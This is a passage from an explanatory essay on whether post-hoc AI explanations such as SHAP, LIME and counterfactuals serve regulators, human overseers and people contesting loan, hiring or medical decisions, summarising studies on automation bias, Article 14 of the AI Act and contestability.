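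Explanation methods also disagreed more about German loan applicants, each described by 20 inputs, than about the COMPAS defendants. This is a bad sign for banks, since real credit models can have hundreds of inputs.

Explanations can disagree and all be true. In the example with debts and missed payments, SHAP attributes half of the refusal to the applicant's debts, and a counterfactual shows that paying them off would be enough to get the loan. Both are true, but they answer different questions, and people often don't know which one a method answers. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met such disagreements at work how they dealt with them. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing their favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

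### Many defensible explanations to choose from

An engineer who picks the wrong method wastes some time. A bank that has just refused someone a loan has a reason to pick the method that suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, build their argument on this difference:

1. An explanation helps a person challenge a decision or do better next time only if it is true.
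2. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so many different explanations are equally defensible.
3. The firm chooses which one to give, and it benefits if the person can't use the explanation against it.
4. So explanations of this kind can't do the job that the law gives them when the two sides have opposing interests.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Bordt and colleagues support with experiments. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. All of them are true, and the bank decides which one our applicant sees.

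SHAP also requires someone to choose which people make up the average that an applicant is compared with. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an applicant's risk for every £1,000 of debt and subtracts 0.01 for every £1,000 of income. For a model like this, the SHAP value of an input is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. Our applicant earns £30,000 and owes £20,000.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | SHAP value of her income | SHAP value of her debt |
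|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £45,000 | £15,000 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Applicants under 30 | £30,000 | £5,000 | 0 | +0.15 |

Her income is the main reason for her refusal when she is compared with the first group. When she is compared with the second, the main reason is her debt, and her income plays no part. Both explanations use the same model and method, and every number is exact, so a court could find it hard to say which comparison was wrong. Research has also shown that firms can deliberately manipulate explanations, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on their doing so.

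Some of their evidence is weaker. They trained two models that agreed on 94% of cases and found that SHAP could explain the same decision differently under each. But two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give different explanations. The problem comes from the bank's freedom to choose its model, and perfect explanations would not remove it.

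A regulator could also limit the choice by naming the method, the settings and the comparison group. US credit rules already do something like this for old scorecards, where one accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Bordt and colleagues would reply that no comparison is the correct one, but lawmakers often have to choose among several reasonable rules, and a fixed rule would at least stop each bank from choosing the comparison that suited it. The rule would not make the explanation more useful to an applicant with a different question.

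Bordt and colleagues' most practical point is that an examiner can't tell whether an explanation matches the model without running the model. Once she can run it, she can test it for discrimination directly and no longer needs the bank's explanation. If lawmakers don't want to leave firms any discretion, Bordt and colleagues think they have to forbid opaque models, which leads back to Rudin's proposal.

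### What these methods do well

Most of the critics accept that explanations are useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues report experiments in which LIME helped people choose between classifiers, improve a bad one and see why one didn't deserve their trust. The engineer who learned that a classifier relied on snow could check this by showing it a husky on grass, so the explanation only had to suggest a good test. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want the field to stop explaining opaque models after the fact and have experts verify the models' outputs instead, but they too value the tools for debugging.

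SHAP also gives an exact answer to the question it was designed for. If a bank wants to know how an applicant's score differs from the average, and specifies the comparison group, the calculation has one right answer. For an additive model, the SHAP value of income is the height of the income curve at the applicant's income minus the curve's average height. Plotting these values for many applicants reproduces the curve, so people can see how a raise would change the score. A single value doesn't show this, as the zero in the three-income example illustrates.

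*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* tries to supply the missing information. One of its example cards is for a person whom a decision tree, trained on old German data, refused a loan. The counterfactual advises her to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that

- the advice still holds if she saves more than that, as long as she doesn't open a current account
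- her housing and her other loans make no difference
- a new job or a change in the number of people who depend on her could alter the result.

This turns a single point into a region. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative, in Günther and colleagues' sense, if the bank can state such a region around it or if the same change would work for everyone in a region around the applicant. Otherwise, it is uninformative. A region can still be too small to be useful in practice, but the card would show the applicant that.

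In the paper's other example, a doctor uses SHAP values to understand a prediction of heart disease. The doctor might see in a plot that the SHAP values for age rise as patients get older, and conclude that the predicted risk rises too. In one case the plot rose, but raising the patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other inputs also changed. The card therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each one, and draws the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk as two lines around the plot. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to use the plot to judge how risk changes with age.

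An examiner can prove a false card wrong, an advantage the paper doesn't stress. If a bank promises approval to anyone in a certain region, one refused application from that region disproves the promise. Nobody can refute the statement that income was the main reason for a decision without first agreeing on a comparison group. But a card doesn't stop the bank from choosing the most convenient of 100 counterfactuals, and it describes the current model, which the bank may replace before the applicant has saved enough to qualify. Nobody has yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

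### Which policy purposes survive

After-the-fact explanations are most defensible as a way to find faults. A rule requiring developers to use them to look for problems before release is sensible, provided that the developers confirm what they find by testing the model.

The bank can still advise our applicant on how to get a better decision, but the advice must be more limited. Before telling her that £45,000 would be enough, the bank should run the model on her file with that change, and on similar files. It should also state how far her circumstances can change before the advice no longer holds. SHAP values are unsuitable for this because they don't show how a change would affect the decision.

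Short lists of reasons, such as those in US letters refusing credit, can be checked against the model if the regulator specifies what question the reasons must answer. A bank can then calculate which factors most separated an applicant from a specified group, and an examiner can repeat the calculation. If the regulator doesn't specify the question, two banks with identical models could give the same person different reasons, and both could claim to be accurate. An applicant seeking grounds for an appeal would also need to know the reasons the bank left out.

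A SHAP value of 0 does not prove that a model ignored an input. In the three-income example, income had a SHAP value of 0 although it could move the score by 0.3 in either direction. A SHAP value of 0 for our applicant's place of birth would therefore not rule out discrimination by the bank, even in her own case. A supervisor would still need to run Krishnan's test, changing the place of birth in many files, and should also vary inputs that could stand in for it, such as the address.

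SHAP values also don't show how well a bank understands its model. Exact SHAP values always add up to the score, whether the model is a four-line table or a network with a billion parameters, so a bank that wants one of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' waivers can't use them as evidence that its explainability gap is small. A better test would be to have the bank's staff use the explanations to predict how the model will score new applicants, and count how often they are right.

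## Whether explanations help human overseers

Even a true explanation protects nobody unless someone uses it. Suppose a mistyped date of birth produced our loan applicant's score, and an explanation shows that this date was the main reason. For the explanation to save her loan, the loan officer has to

1. read it
2. understand what it says about the model
3. notice that something is wrong
4. have the time and authority to overrule the score.

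If correcting a system's error takes four steps, and officers manage each step in 80% of the cases that reach it, they correct only about 41% of the errors (0.8⁴). Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people completing these steps, because overseers are meant to interpret a system's output and override it when necessary. Researchers usually test this process by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing those who see an explanation with those who don't.

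### Doctors using language models

Some of the best recent evidence that explanations help overseers comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave one group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another group a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and the third group step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that got little or no explanation.

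Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the versions were equally right or wrong, but that comparison left out cases where the AI's help mattered more.

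The study also recorded how often radiologists followed GPT-4. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| What radiologists saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The results of Spitzer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning caught errors much better than those who saw a ranked list, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), so they probably weren't checking it closely. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

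Citations seem easier to check than reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

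| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to CORA's answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept their own answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Relying on the sources was generally sensible, since CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had the right answer gave it up. The numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign convincing sources at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously.

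### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations can expose a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

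The clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, to establish a baseline. In six others, they also saw estimates from a model, which was standard in three vignettes and deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations as well, which were heatmaps that coloured the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on most. The other 231 saw only the estimates.

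The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A clinician who saw that the heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs had good reason to ignore the model's rating.

| Model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
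|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The improvement of 2.3 points (the figures are rounded) was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have done nothing or undone as much as two-thirds of the harm, but they almost certainly didn't undo all of it.

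Clinicians could have failed to understand the heatmaps or failed to spot the error. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but a clinician still has to work out that a highlighted collarbone means the model is responding to age. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for such a bias.

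Other clinical studies give mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

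Some of the favourable results don't bear on oversight. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the AI was right, so it couldn't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, which studied lay people reading radiology reports, is more relevant. It found that when both the reader and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right answer. An explanation can apparently give people a reason to reconsider their own answer as well as the AI's.

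### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

If people can read a model, the model itself might be a better explanation than a heatmap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

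People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see inside the model saw that each bathroom added $350,000, which should have made the mistake obvious, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see inside it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

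Two changes to the procedure helped people who saw inside the model correct its mistakes. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing inside the model almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the model had distracted people from the apartment.

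This is a problem for using Rudin's proposal to improve oversight, but not for using it to let experts inspect a model before use. A loan officer with forty files to finish is assessing applicants, not studying the model as the doctors who found the asthma pattern were.

### Judging better or agreeing more

If an AI is usually right, an explanation can improve people's results just by making them agree with it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate when people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. The rate of appropriate reliance was 61.8% with advice alone, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% with both explanations and separate advice for each type of data.

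To see how such a rise can happen without better judgement, suppose that people follow a share f of the advice at random. Then

appropriate reliance = 0.75 × f + 0.25 × (1 − f)

If people follow the advice 74% of the time, they decide correctly 62% of the time. If they follow it 84% of the time, their accuracy rises to 67%, although they still can't tell good advice from bad. Similarly, the groups in the experiment differed in how often they followed the advice, but not in how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

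In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

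What mattered more was who was better at the task to begin with. One study in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. Human oversight therefore works worst where the machine outperforms its overseer, and institutions often buy a machine because it performs better than the people who will oversee it.

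The analysis doesn't prove that explanations never help. It compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and their results vary widely. It also measures overall performance, so an explanation that made people catch more errors but reject more good advice could appear to have no effect.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often ignore explanations because checking one takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes. In the first experiment, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

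The highlighted route didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 mazes. On 50 by 50 mazes, which take a long time to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer earned them more money.

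A simple version of the argument is that people check advice when

chance it is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × value of correcting it > cost of checking

Suppose a bank's model makes the wrong decision on 5% of applicants, an explanation would reveal half of these errors to the officer checking the decisions, and each correction is worth £400 to the bank. Each check is then worth £10 on average. If a check takes half an hour and costs £15 in wages, the bank loses money on it. If a better explanation cuts the cost to £5, the bank gains. But if the bank then buys a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth only £2, and on these figures the officer should stop checking. The calculation leaves out the harm a mistaken refusal does to the applicant.

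Unlike most real explanations, a maze route that passes through a wall proves that the AI's answer is wrong, however the AI found it. Even when a list of SHAP values is faithful to the model, the officer needs other knowledge to tell whether a large value for debt is a mistake.

### What oversight policies assume

In most of these experiments, people could overrule the AI but still followed bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it, affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among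 very experienced ones. Few real systems would be wrong so often, so these figures are better evidence of the danger of a wrong suggestion than of how many errors to expect in a hospital.

Many laws nevertheless treat a human overseer as a safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and found three approaches:

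- Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. An agency can avoid many of these rules by having someone approve the machine's decisions without thinking about them.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. US judges have discretion over risk scores, but they often use it to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
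- Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that overseers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Several recommend explanations for this purpose.

Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Exceptions include child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A policy that wrongly assumes effective oversight can do harm by making a bad algorithm seem safe and putting the blame on junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

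Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that their staff can oversee it. The public would review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The survey predates the final AI Act and most research on language models, but the trials with radiologists and dermatologists only partly support Green's critics. Both groups became more accurate with AI but still accepted many wrong answers.

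### What Article 14 could require in practice

Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) gives the example of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The paper also cites Article 26, which requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers and give them enough authority. That helps with the final step in oversight, but a competent officer with full authority can still miss a mistyped date.

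An answer the officer can check would help more in such a case. The bank's system could display our applicant's date of birth next to a copy of her passport, so that the officer can compare them in seconds. A language model that reads benefit letters could show the sentence each fact came from. The officer needs to see the original sentence because a citation that only looks relevant can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it seems to have done for CORA's users.

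Where nobody can check the answer quickly, the overseer could record her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This seemed to help in the apartment experiment. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which making people think before they saw the AI's explanation made them rely less on correct advice as well as incorrect advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In medicine, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis only if doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Judging first therefore makes most sense when following wrong advice is more dangerous than ignoring good advice.

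Displaying a model's confidence can show the officer which files to check. If the model reports low confidence for 10% of applicants and half of its errors fall among them, she might catch half of the errors by examining a tenth of the files. But this works only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, and a model that has learned to link old age with pneumonia may report high confidence even when it is wrong. The average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is also discouraging. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial planned for 50 participants, is testing whether colour-coded confidence signals and information about the model's usual accuracy make physicians accept wrong advice less often.

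*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including whether more than one person oversees each case. If two reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, only 36% of errors get past both. But if both have seen the same score, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds much less. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the second reviewer sees neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision.

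A bank or hospital can measure whether its overseers catch errors, whichever design it chooses. It could add 100 past cases with known mistakes to their normal work and count how many they correct, without letting any of these decisions take effect. If they corrected 40, their true correction rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. A regulator could ask for this figure with and without the explanation, and the bank or hospital could drop an explanation that made no difference.

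## Whether explanations let people challenge a decision

When a loan officer misses a mistake, the applicant may be the only other person with a reason to look for it. If she accepts a refusal, she can ask what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Recourse requires her to become a safer borrower, for example by earning more. If she thinks the bank misjudged her, she can contest the refusal and try to get it reversed, but she has to show that she was already a safe enough borrower.

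Telling a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000 helps with recourse, but it doesn't suggest that refusing her at £30,000 was a mistake. Many lawyers and computer scientists have expected explanations to help people both seek recourse and contest decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that standard explanations are a weak basis for contesting a decision and that people need other kinds of evidence.

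### When a refusal breaks the bank's own rules

Suppose the bank's policy is to lend to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Under such a policy, Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal normatively contestable if our applicant would in fact have repaid, because the bank wants to lend to people who repay. They call it epistemically contestable if the facts about her put her true chance of repaying above 80%. The policy is

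lend if p(true facts) > 0.8

but the bank can only apply

lend if p̂(recorded facts) > 0.8

where p is the share of people with those facts who repay, and p̂ is the model's estimate of that share. The bank can therefore go wrong because its estimate is off or because its records are.

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 72% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses her because this is below its cutoff. If 85% of people like her repay, the refusal is epistemically contestable, because an accurate estimate would have cleared the cutoff. If 75% do, the bank has followed its policy correctly, even though three out of four people like her whom it refuses would have repaid. She may be one of them, but she can't prove it without getting the loan.

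Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank only to principles it already accepts, because most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the bank itself. They therefore don't ask whether 80% is a fair threshold.

### What an odd explanation proves

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on old German loan records. It rejected a request for 1,344 Deutschmarks, but a counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved 1,382. LIME, another explanation method, also showed that asking for more helped. Since a larger loan should be harder to get, the model made a mistake, but the explanations don't show whether it was wrong to reject 1,344 or to approve 1,382.

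They also give a numerical example, which I have adapted slightly. A bank lends to applicants when its model puts their chance of repaying above 50%. The model has a single input, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and happens to equal the applicant's true chance of repaying. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
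|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

An applicant with x = 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She thinks such a small difference shouldn't matter, and she is right, but only because the bank should have refused the loan at 0.26 too. LIME proves even less. For another applicant, with x around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, so LIME shows a higher x counting against her when it should count in her favour. Although the estimates are wrong, the model makes the right decision for her and for everyone within 0.1 of her.

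Günther and colleagues' theorem was about explanations that reveal nothing certain about how a model treats other people. Here the explanation reveals an error in how the model treats people similar to the applicant, but almost every model makes errors somewhere, so this error is a poor reason to reverse the decision about her. The applicant's intuition may also be wrong. For example, a bank can have a good reason to lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

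The German example is extreme because Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and their tree was right in 68% of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But if a real bank's model did this, the applicant would have a good reason to ask the bank to reconsider, because if the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong and the bank doesn't know which.

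Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They ask only for the first, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for the second. An odd counterfactual can be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

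### Wrong data, conflicting models and neglected facts

Freiesleben and colleagues think that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the bank has wrong data. Suppose its records include a £12,000 debt that belongs to someone with the same name as our applicant, and removing it raises the model's estimate from 72% to 86%. The bank can't easily resist this challenge without questioning its own model. To bring the challenge, she has to see her record, prove the error and get the bank to run the model again, but she doesn't have to know how the model weighs debt.

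Huang and Grote agree that explanations are an inefficient way to find such errors. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual that mentions the ratio would alert her, but the bank might send her one about something else. Asking her to confirm her record would be easier and more reliable.

Even a crude reason can help if it identifies a record to check. A borrower told Ireland's Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman that his credit union had refused him a car loan because of two old debts on the national credit register, for €950 and €675. The credit union couldn't say where the debts came from, so he requested the record himself. By contrast, HSBC told a customer in 2025 that it had refused him a £20,000 loan because of credit scoring. The credit reference agency had nothing on record that would explain the refusal.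 The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint because HSBC had given its main reason and the details were commercially sensitive, so he still had no fact to dispute.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models, or predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains its model 100 times, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting values. Sixty of the models refuse our applicant and 40 approve her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 models have got her wrong. In general,

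chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that approve) and (share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell people this figure, but it is easy to misread. A 40% chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that her refusal was wrong. If the facts warrant a refusal, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. The split shows that her result depended heavily on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at her file but doesn't prove that she should get the loan. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove that a refusal was right either, since all 100 may have learned the same false pattern from the same data.

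The third kind is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. Suppose 75% of people with our applicant's recorded facts repay, but she is about to inherit enough to clear her debts, and 90% of people with the same recorded facts and such an inheritance repay. The refusal was correct on the facts the bank had, but incorrect once the bank counts the inheritance. Similarly, a student accused of cheating could produce her drafts.

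Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more facts in ideal predictions doesn't increase the number of wrong decisions on average. The proof applies to a threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 80%, extra facts can increase the number of wrong decisions, but they can't increase the bank's expected loss if the bank treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good borrower. In practice, the bank has no figure like the 90%, so a reviewer has to estimate how much the inheritance matters, knowing that the applicant will mention only facts that help her.

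An explanation can show a person which fact to use in challenging a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun. A counterfactual explanation shows that the prediction depends on his being vegan. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can now argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. To do so he needs a lot of medical knowledge, perhaps more than the example suggests, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

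### When one counterfactual is enough

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the best-known case for counterfactual explanations in 2017. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, they argue that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions by showing which factors contributed to them. A bank can provide this information cheaply and without explaining how the model works internally. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Wachter and her co-authors never established when such a challenge should succeed.

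A challenge to a decision should succeed when the factor behind the decision is unlawful. The lender Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have met its criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A tribunal found that the company had discriminated against him by using age, gender, language and place of residence. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* adds that the tribunal backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000, and that the lender hadn't assessed the man's own finances.

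This refusal might have been epistemically correct under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions. If Finnish-speaking men in rural areas did repay less often, the estimate could have been accurate and the refusal still illegal. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise such objections but deliberately leave them to research on fairness. Huang and Grote put discrimination first, which is the most important difference between the papers. Even if explanations rarely prove a prediction wrong, they may still help someone with a discrimination claim.

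Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because a firm can choose a true one that leaves out the unlawful factor. Huang and Grote think people should be able to rely on any change that would have reversed the decision, not just the smallest. To show discrimination, people mostly need to vary characteristics they can't change, while for recourse they need to vary ones they can, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

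Checking whether characteristics such as race and sex affected a decision can take many counterfactuals, because changing one at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but accepted as a white man. With five such characteristics, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of changes to check. Even a relevant counterfactual may not settle the case. Kyle Behm would have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused his low score on the personality test, and that the disorder didn't affect his work.

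Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose which inputs to change and test those changes on the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. The limit makes it harder to copy the model or infer private information from its outputs. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs, mainly to see whether correcting a mistake changes the result.

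In Finland, a public ombudsman took the man's case to the tribunal. If such checks were left to individuals, many problems would go unnoticed, because lenders don't always look for unlawful factors themselves. In April 2026, Finland's financial supervisor reported that some lenders had not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law (FIN-FSA, 2026).

### A right to test the model

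Stewart turns the idea into a detailed legal right. Someone whom an algorithm has harmed could ask for access within 30 days and would receive

- a test version of the exact model that made the decision
- up to 50 queries, of which 10 to 15 would cover standard protected characteristics
- scores, confidence intervals and rankings for each altered file, but not the model's code or training data
- a report in plain language, with publicly funded help for complicated cases.

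In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The increase gives her grounds to appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that shouldn't matter moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or if at least three changes fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

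If Maria changes only the graduation year, her file may show a degree from 2011 and a graduate job from 1995, and the employer could still argue that the model reacted to the contradiction. A dishonest employer could also make the model behave better in test mode, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Stewart suggests surprise tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

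Stewart cites 168 legal disputes over algorithms to support the proposal. Claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without access in 1 of 11. With access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

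These figures are weak evidence that access helps people win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers may avoid cases they can't prove, and that strong cases may be more likely to get access. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline cases counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if they could only make general complaints. This measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case was to begin with.

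### How often people appeal and win

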